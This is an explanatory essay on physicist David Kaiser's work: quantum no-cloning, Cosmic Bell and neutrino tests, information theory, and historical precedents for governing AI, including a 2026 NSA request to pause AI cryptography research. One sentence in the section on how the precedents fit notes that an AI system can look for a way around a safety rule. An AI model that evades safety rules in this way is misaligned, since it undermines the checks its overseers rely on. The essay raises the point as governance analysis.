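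T(a|ψ⟩ + b|φ⟩)|0⟩ = a|ψ⟩|ψ⟩ + b|φ⟩|φ⟩

(a|ψ⟩ + b|φ⟩)(a|ψ⟩ + b|φ⟩) = a²|ψ⟩|ψ⟩ + b²|φ⟩|φ⟩ + ab|ψ⟩|φ⟩ + ab|φ⟩|ψ⟩

These are the same only if a or b is zero. Computers can still copy files, because the states that stand for 0 and 1 are perfectly distinguishable.

The proof also shows that Bob would learn nothing. A diagonal photon is an equal superposition of horizontal and vertical. A machine that copies horizontal and vertical photons would turn it into a superposition of "all horizontal" and "all vertical", so Bob would find that all his photons matched each other, whatever Alice had done.

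The theorem matters to quantum cryptography, in which two people can create a secret key by sending photons in states that an eavesdropper does not know. An eavesdropper who could copy each photon and send the original on would leave no trace. Since copying is impossible, the eavesdropper has to interfere with the photons themselves, which causes errors that the users can detect. Stephen Wiesner had used the same principle around 1970 to design banknotes that no one could forge. A journal rejected his paper, which did not appear until 1983.

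### How much credit the group deserves

Kaiser writes that the theorem "emerged directly from" the group's efforts. The evidence for Herbert's part in this is good. Wootters and Zurek referred to his paper in their first sentence, and Dieks analysed the FLASH scheme in detail. Even Ghirardi says in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013) that Herbert's mistake triggered the theorem.

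But other physicists had already proved it, in part or in full. According to Peres, Ghirardi's referee report contained a special case. Ortigoso found that James Park had published a full proof in 1970, in the first issue of the same journal that later printed Herbert's paper. Park's article had only 11 citations when Ortigoso wrote, and none mentioned the proof. Ortigoso therefore finds it plausible, as Peres and Kaiser do, that physicists needed a flagrantly wrong paper to make them pay attention.

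Ten years after publication, Wootters and Zurek's paper had only 29 citations, and Dieks's had 11. Physicists began citing the papers often around 1998, after other important work on quantum information. Herbert's link to the theorem is therefore much firmer than the Berkeley group's link to today's field of quantum information.

Several reviewers had doubts of this kind. Schweber (2011), reviewing *How the Hippies Saved Physics* for *Physics Today*, wrote that Kaiser "would like to have us believe" that the group helped to change how physicists think about information. Schweber objected that Bell's theorem had not been obscure, since Clauser and Eugene Wigner, among others, had worked on it. Clauser's first experiment came three years before the group formed. George Johnson, who reviewed the book for the *New York Times*, enjoyed it but was not persuaded that the hippies had mattered as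 much as Kaiser suggests. The physicist Chris Sachrajda (2012) thought the group's search for links with parapsychology "proved fruitless" but credited it with adding to the understanding of physics along the way.

Kaiser says in the introduction that the title is facetious, a play on Thomas Cahill's *How the Irish Saved Civilization*. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes "saved" literally, but it does not fully answer Schweber, because Kaiser also writes there, apparently in earnest, that quantum information science "was born" from the group's battles over Bell's theorem. The book better supports the smaller claim that people with odd motives and no careers to protect asked a useful question that most physicists were neglecting.

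### The freedom-of-choice loophole

Early tests of Bell's inequality left three main loopholes, ways that local causes might still explain the results. The locality loophole is that a signal no faster than light might pass between the two sides during a measurement. Alain Aspect's group near Paris addressed this in 1982 by switching the settings every 10 billionths of a second, while the photons were in flight. The fair-sampling loophole arises because detectors miss many particles, and those they catch might not be typical. If each detector catches less than 82.8% of the particles, a local theory can account for the quantum result. Three groups closed both loopholes at once in 2015.

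Clauser, Horne and Shimony pointed out the remaining loophole in 1976, in *Epistemological Letters*. Bell had assumed that the choice of measurement settings is independent of the particles' hidden properties. If some earlier event influenced both, each particle could leave the source with a result fixed only for the angle at which it would be measured, and the argument that S cannot exceed 2 would fail.

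A local theory that uses this freedom-of-choice loophole can reproduce the quantum correlations if the settings and the hidden properties share just 1/22 of a bit of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Theories that use the locality loophole need at least a full bit. Experimenters usually choose settings with quantum random number generators, but this is somewhat circular, because the randomness of quantum events is part of what the test is meant to establish.

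*Testing Bell's Inequality with Cosmic Photons* (Gallicchio, Friedman and Kaiser, 2013), published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2014, proposed using light from distant quasars, which are extremely bright centres of galaxies, to choose the measurement settings. If two quasars lie on opposite sides of the sky and are far enough away, no event since the Big Bang can have influenced both. Any coordination would then have to be billions of years old, whereas in earlier experiments it could have happened less than a thousandth of a second before the measurement.

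### Letting stars and quasars choose

Kaiser and his colleagues first tried the idea with stars in our own galaxy, working with Anton Zeilinger's group in Vienna. Zeilinger later shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics with Clauser and Aspect for experiments with entangled photons. *Cosmic Bell Test* (Handsteiner, Friedman and colleagues 2016), published in 2017, describes the experiment. A source at a research institute sent entangled photons through the open air to the Austrian National Bank, about 560 metres away, and to a university building about 1,150 metres away in roughly the opposite direction.

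At each station, a small telescope pointed out of a window at a star. A filter separated the starlight into photons redder and bluer than about 700 nanometres. A red photon switched the detector to one angle and a blue photon to the other. The team used each setting for only a few millionths of a second, so that no information about it could reach the other station in time to affect the measurement there.

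The team made two three-minute runs in April 2016. S was 2.43 in the first and 2.50 in the second, violating Bell's inequality by at least 7.3 and 11.9 standard deviations. To calculate these minimums, the team assumed that a hidden mechanism could use every setting that came from stray light or detector noise to push S to 4, the largest value that arithmetic allows.

The nearer star in each run was about 600 light-years away, so a mechanism that influenced the starlight at its source must have acted about 600 years ago or earlier. The nearer star sets the limit because a mechanism needs to influence only one of the two settings. Since 600 years is very short on a cosmic scale, the test excluded only about a hundred-thousandth of one percent of the region of space and time from which any influence could have reached the experiment.

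The quasar test followed in January 2018 on La Palma in the Canary Islands. Rauch, Handsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Cosmic Bell Test using Random Measurement Settings from High-Redshift Quasars*, describe using two telescopes with mirrors about four metres wide, one at each detector station. The source of entangled photons sat in a container between them, about 500 metres from each. (The container also crashed into a third telescope in a storm.)

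The main run lasted 17 minutes and used light that had left one quasar 7.78 billion years ago and the other 12.21 billion years ago. S was 2.65, a violation by 9.3 standard deviations, and the run excluded 96% of the relevant region of space and time. A second run, lasting 12 minutes, replaced the first quasar with a nearer one, whose light was 3.22 billion years old. S was 2.63, a violation by 7.1 standard deviations.

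The test did not quite achieve what the 2014 paper had proposed. The two quasars in the main run were not far enough apart to be completely independent, so an event in the first 650 million years after the Big Bang could have influenced both. Rauch and colleagues suggest going further back with the cosmic microwave background, or perhaps with neutrinos or gravitational waves from the early universe.

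Local causes also remain logically possible for other reasons. The team had to assume that nothing had selectively changed the colour of the quasar light on its way to Earth, and that the entangled photons they detected were a fair sample, since many get lost in open air. *Testing Local Realism into the Past without Detection and Locality Loopholes* (2018), from Jian-Wei Pan's group in Shanghai, reports a starlight test that also closed the locality and fair-sampling loopholes by sending the photons a short distance through optical fibres. The test needed very bright, nearby stars, so it moved the latest possible date for any local mechanism back by only 11 years, and its result was statistically weaker, at about 3.4 standard deviations.

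No experiment can exclude superdeterminism, the idea that conditions at the start of the universe fixed every later event, including every measurement setting, as Handsteiner and colleagues acknowledge in a note. But the freedom-of-choice loophole does not require superdeterminism, and the Cosmic Bell tests make the more modest versions, in which some ordinary event in the recent past explains the results, much harder to defend. The tests are not evidence against theories such as Bohmian mechanics that allow distant particles to affect each other instantly, because Bell's inequality does not apply to them.

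The loopholes also matter for quantum encryption, because many designs include a Bell test to check that a channel is secure. Kaiser points out that if local causes could imitate the quantum result, an eavesdropper might in principle do the same.

### Neutrinos over 450 miles

Kaiser has also helped to test superposition in single particles. *Violation of the Leggett-Garg Inequality in Neutrino Oscillations* (Formaggio, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016) used data from MINOS, an experiment that sent a beam of neutrinos 735 kilometres (about 450 miles) from Fermilab in Illinois to a detector in Minnesota. Neutrinos come in three types, or "flavours". They change from one to another as they travel and, according to quantum theory, are in a superposition of flavours while they do so.

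The Leggett-Garg inequality is a counterpart of Bell's that compares one system at different times. If C₁₂ is the correlation between measurements at times 1 and 2, and so on, then

C₁₂ + C₂₃ − C₁₃ ≤ 1

for a system that has a definite state at every moment and that measurement does not disturb. Quantum theory allows up to 1.5. No one can measure the same neutrino repeatedly, but how far a neutrino has got in its cycle of changes depends on its energy as well as its travel time. The researchers therefore compared neutrinos of different energies over the same distance.

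They found 82 suitable combinations of three energies, and 64 of them broke the limit, 6.2 standard deviations more than a classical model predicts. The combinations are not independent because they reuse the same measurements, so the researchers used simulations to account for the overlap. They also assumed that all the neutrinos started out alike and that the changes depend only on the time elapsed, so the result rules out only one class of classical theories. In *Evaluation of the Leggett-Garg inequality by means of the neutrino oscillations*, Zamora Barrios and Acero (2024) also found a strong violation in the MINOS data and in data from Daya Bay, a reactor experiment in China, but weaker evidence from two other experiments, RENO and NOvA.

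## Computing, information and the governance of AI

Physicists use bits to measure how much help a local theory would need to imitate quantum correlations. The bit comes from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Kaiser compares Shannon's idea of information with that of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, in *"Information" for Wiener, for Shannon, and for Us*, a chapter in *Possible Minds: 25 Ways of Looking at AI* (2019). He has since helped to bring ethics into MIT's computing courses and has used the history of nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and lie detectors to argue for public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI).

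### Shannon's bits and Wiener's feedback

Shannon was an engineer at Bell Laboratories who wanted to know how much a communication line could carry. His measure depends only on how likely each message is. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rarer outcomes carry more. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the average per toss is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

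Each toss of a fair coin gives exactly 1 bit of information. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, each head gives only 0.15 bits, because heads is the likely result, and each tail gives 3.32. The average is about 0.47 bits per toss, so an engineer could compress the record of 1,000 tosses into roughly 470 binary digits.

The calculation is the same whether the toss decides who washes the dishes or who goes to prison. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) point out in *Shannon information and integrated information* that the theory has been extremely successful even though it ignores what messages mean.

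Cybernetics is Wiener's theory of control and communication through feedback, in machines and living things. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next measurement. The reading matters because of what the thermostat does with it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener wrote that "to live effectively is to live with adequate information". Information can be adequate only for some purpose, and a count of bits does not take that purpose into account. Wiener had independently reached almost the same formula as Shannon, so they differed less over the mathematics than over what information was.

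Kaiser finds much of Wiener's book prescient. Wiener expected feedback loops to connect machines with other machines as well as with people, and thought automation would reach office work as readily as manual labour. He also imagined sending an object's pattern over a long distance and building the object at the other end, which Kaiser compares to networked 3D printers. But Kaiser thinks many of the book's central arguments are closer to the 19th century than the 21st. In particular, Wiener seems never to have fully accepted Shannon's treatment of information as bits without meaning. The physicist Seth Lloyd reached a similar verdict in another chapter of *Possible Minds*, *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*, where he calls Wiener's book both remarkably prescient and "remarkably wrong".

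Shannon's theory underlies modern machine learning, and Kaiser asks how future AI might differ if its builders returned to Wiener's idea of information. The first stage of training a language model uses Shannon's measure. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its error is the number of bits that the actual word carries. If the model gave that word a probability of 1/8, the error is 3 bits, whether or not the sentence is true or useful to anyone. Developers now add stages that reward the model for giving answers people prefer or for solving a problem, which is closer to Wiener's feedback. The choice between the two ideas is therefore less stark than it looked in 2019, although a reward is only a rough substitute for what people need.

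### Teaching the responsibilities of computing

In 2019 MIT's new college of computing made Kaiser and the roboticist Julie Shah associate deans for Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing. They wanted students to encounter social and ethical questions in their ordinary technical courses. According to MIT News' *David Kaiser and Julie Shah on social and ethical responsibilities of computing*, groups of 8 to 12 people from across the institute met each semester to write new assignments and projects. Graduate students in computing, philosophy and the history of science redesigned all 12 weekly labs of the introductory machine-learning course. The course had 600 students in one semester, so the new material reached nearly 15% of MIT's undergraduates. These numbers don't measure whether the material changed how students design systems.

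Kaiser and Shah also edited a series of short, peer-reviewed case studies. The series began in February 2021 and is free online, and MIT OpenCourseWare still offered it in spring 2026. In a November 2021 presentation on SERC, Kaiser highlighted a case study by Harini Suresh and John Guttag on how machine learning can cause harm at every stage, from collecting data to using the finished model. For example, if developers use arrest records to measure crime, their model learns where the police make arrests, and adding more arrest records will not correct the error.

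In Zimmerman's *A responsible path to computing advances* (2020), Kaiser discussed proposals to ban facial recognition in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and neighbouring Somerville. He doubted that "all-or-nothing solutions" were best and suggested bringing residents and researchers together, as Cambridge had done in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms.

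### Three precedents for AI

Kaiser and the historian Marc Aidinoff developed this idea in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a May 2024 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A longer version, *We've Been Here Before*, followed in a 2025 book. They argue that no single precedent fits AI, so policymakers should compare several.

Their first case is nuclear secrecy. Chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938. The following spring Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, urged his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Szilard then proposed that journals accept papers, to record who had found what, but delay printing them until it was safe. Some journals agreed, but he could not enforce the plan. It also had an unintended effect in the Soviet Union,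 where Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that the *Physical Review* was printing fewer papers on fission. They took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible and pressed their government harder to act.

The Manhattan Project replaced voluntary silence with military control in 1942. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made whole categories of nuclear knowledge "born secret", meaning secret by default until officials reviewed them. Young scientists had successfully lobbied for civilian control of nuclear energy, but the FBI and a congressional committee then targeted their organisation with leaks and accusations of communist sympathies. Officials often kept relevant information from the accused scientists' lawyers on grounds of national security.

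Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that some nuclear secrets needed protection, but they argue that the system blocked legitimate research and silenced critics, while the Soviet Union, helped by spies, still built fission and fusion bombs within a few years. They add that excessive secrecy "arguably" accelerated the arms race. Kurchatov's reaction gives this some support, but no one can say how fast the Soviet programme would have moved if American physicists had published freely.

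Recombinant DNA is the more hopeful case. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other biologists called for a pause in some experiments, because a modified microbe might resist antibiotics or carry cancer-causing genes. Participants in a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, extended the pause and proposed safety rules that became the basis of federal guidelines in June 1976. Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of responsible self-policing.

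Aidinoff and Kaiser think this leaves out the more important half of the story. On the evening officials announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, opened a public hearing on the experiments that Harvard and MIT were planning. A review board then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Researchers explained their plans to nonscientists and debated safety rules with them, knowing the city might ban the work if the board could not agree. The board asked for a permanent biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. The city council passed the resulting ordinance unanimously in February 1977.

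Cambridge soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The ordinance did not prevent this, and Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the public process with building the trust that the industry needed. But Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies to the city anyway. Ann Arbor, Bloomington and Princeton held similar local debates, and comparing how biotechnology developed in these towns would better show how much the rules contributed.

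The third case is a technology that spread with little oversight. In 1921 John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in California, questioned 90 women while a machine continuously recorded their blood pressure. A diamond had disappeared in the boarding house where they lived. One woman's blood pressure dropped sharply, and she confessed after days of further questioning. Newspapers called the machine a "lie detector". American courts soon rejected polygraph evidence because scientists did not generally accept the method, but employers adopted it. A congressional research office estimated in 1983 that organisations outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year to decide whom to employ.

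Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following the same path. They cite a federal evaluation of nearly 200 algorithms, most of which produced false matches about 100 times as often for Black men from West Africa as for white men from Eastern Europe. American police forces can nevertheless buy such systems without meeting any common standard, and some have wrongly arrested Black men after a false match. Aidinoff and Kaiser contrast this with fingerprinting. After a mistaken match put an Oregon lawyer in jail over the 2004 Madrid train bombings, expert panels reviewed the method and changed how examiners are trained.

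Aidinoff and Kaiser call the polygraph's spread "unchecked", which is too strong. Their essay leaves out a 1988 federal law that barred most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants. Facial recognition has met some resistance too, and in 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using it. Both examples support Aidinoff and Kaiser's case for outside oversight, and the 1988 law suggests that oversight can work even when it arrives decades late.

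### Three principles and a statement on science

Aidinoff and Kaiser draw three principles from this history:

- Self-policing is not enough. Scientists are poor at predicting how people will use an invention, so they cannot be expected to know where its limits should lie.
- Oversight must reach beyond researchers. Long public negotiation can produce both trust and clear rules.
- Reviews must recur, because technologies and their uses keep changing. Civil rights organisations should have real power in these reviews.

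Kaiser had held the first view for years. In 2012 he and the ethicist Jonathan Moreno published "Self-Censorship Is Not Enough" in *Nature*. The nuclear case complicates the second principle, because generals, the FBI and Congress were outside the research community and, by Aidinoff and Kaiser's own account, did great damage. The argument therefore depends on oversight being open to the public as well as independent of scientists.

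The longer version of the essay adds another model from the 1970s. After revelations of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress required local boards to review federally funded research on people. Each board must include at least one member who represents concerns from outside science. Aidinoff and Kaiser note that these rules fit AI badly, because few people agreed to have their photographs or medical records used as training data.

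The essay began as a background paper for a retreat on AI and science that the National Academy of Sciences and two Annenberg organisations held in late 2023 and early 2024. The retreat also led to *Protecting Scientific Integrity in an Age of Generative AI*, a statement by Kaiser and 23 others in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2024. They ask scientists to disclose how they use AI, check its results and label artificial data so that no one mistakes it for observations. They also ask scientists and AI developers to consider ethics and fairness, and to keep monitoring AI's effects with public involvement.

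The signatories ask developers to keep old models in long-term archives, because other scientists cannot repeat a study if the model it used is no longer available. They also say that no one should use AI without careful human oversight in decisions about peer review, careers or research funding. They propose that the National Academies set up a council to issue regularly updated guidance.

Like the essay, the statement calls for repeated review and public participation, but it is much weaker on enforcement. The proposed council would give advice, and the statement sets no penalty for a scientist or company that ignores it, so by the standard of Kaiser's own essay this is still largely self-policing.

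### How well the precedents fit

AI spreads much faster than the technologies in Kaiser's examples. Cambridge took two years after Asilomar to pass its ordinance, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. The city could also inspect every laboratory within its limits, but its residents can now use AI models trained anywhere in the world.

AI systems can also take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Biologists in 1974 had a similar worry about microbes that would escape and multiply by themselves, but an AI system, unlike a microbe, can look for a way around a safety rule. This makes safety checks before release less reliable and recurring reviews more important. Speed is a more serious problem for the second principle, because the model in question may be obsolete before months of public debate have ended.

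Aidinoff and Kaiser accept that AI may be a distinct kind of technology, but they do not discuss systems that act on their own. The 2025 version of their essay appears to be Kaiser's latest publication on governing AI. He does not seem to have published a view on whether AI could cause human extinction, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) pays more attention to how technologies differ, comparing four by features that affect how easily governments can control them.

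| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering (1970s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

On this view, the right precedent depends on whether dangerous AI systems turn out to need scarce equipment that inspectors can track. If they do, an international agency like the one for nuclear energy might work. If anyone can build them on ordinary computers, controls on software will probably fail, and shared norms like those biologists developed would be a better model.

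Vermeer is also more positive about nuclear governance than Aidinoff and Kaiser. Dozens of countries could have acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten have, and one of them, South Africa, gave its weapons up. The two accounts are compatible, because Aidinoff and Kaiser are writing about secrecy in the 1940s and 1950s, while most of the successes came from later treaties and controls on materials. Together they suggest that uranium is easier to control than knowledge. This matters for AI because a finished model can be copied like any other file, while the advanced chips used to train it are physical objects.

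The accounts differ more over Asilomar. Vermeer treats it as a success for researchers, who all observed the pause because they formed a small community that agreed on the risks. He doubts that a pause in AI research would work without similar agreement, and notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call for one, including many who had signed it. Aidinoff and Kaiser emphasise that, after the pause, the public demanded more than the scientists had offered. The evidence supports both accounts, since biologists could stop their own experiments for a while but could not settle alone the terms on which the work would resume in a city.

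### The dispute over cryptography research

Vermeer's most cautionary example is encryption. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried to stop public funding of cryptography research and then to restrict the research under arms-export rules. After bad publicity and congressional hearings, the NSA began open talks with universities in 1979. The two sides agreed on limited review, but the agreement later broke down. Export controls continued into the 1990s, but determined users could still get strong encryption. The controls also left deliberately weakened encryption in common standards, which caused security problems for decades.

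The NSA is again trying to limit such research, and the case offers a test of Kaiser's principles, although the comparison is not his. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with it (reported in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei reported that the companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

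The companies guard and police their own research, as Szilard wanted physicists to do. The NSA's request brings in an outside authority, but the agency negotiated in private and has its own interest in reading other people's messages. This arrangement resembles postwar nuclear secrecy more than the Cambridge hearings. Secrecy has also been hard to keep, since rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher circulated online before newspapers reported the request.

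The case for temporary secrecy is stronger here than it was for much of the nuclear system. If researchers publish a weakness before users can replace the encryption, criminals and spies can exploit it. The case for stopping the research is weaker, because laboratories in other countries may find the same weaknesses. Kaiser's principles would allow a delay in publication if people outside the companies and the NSA could regularly review whether it was still needed.
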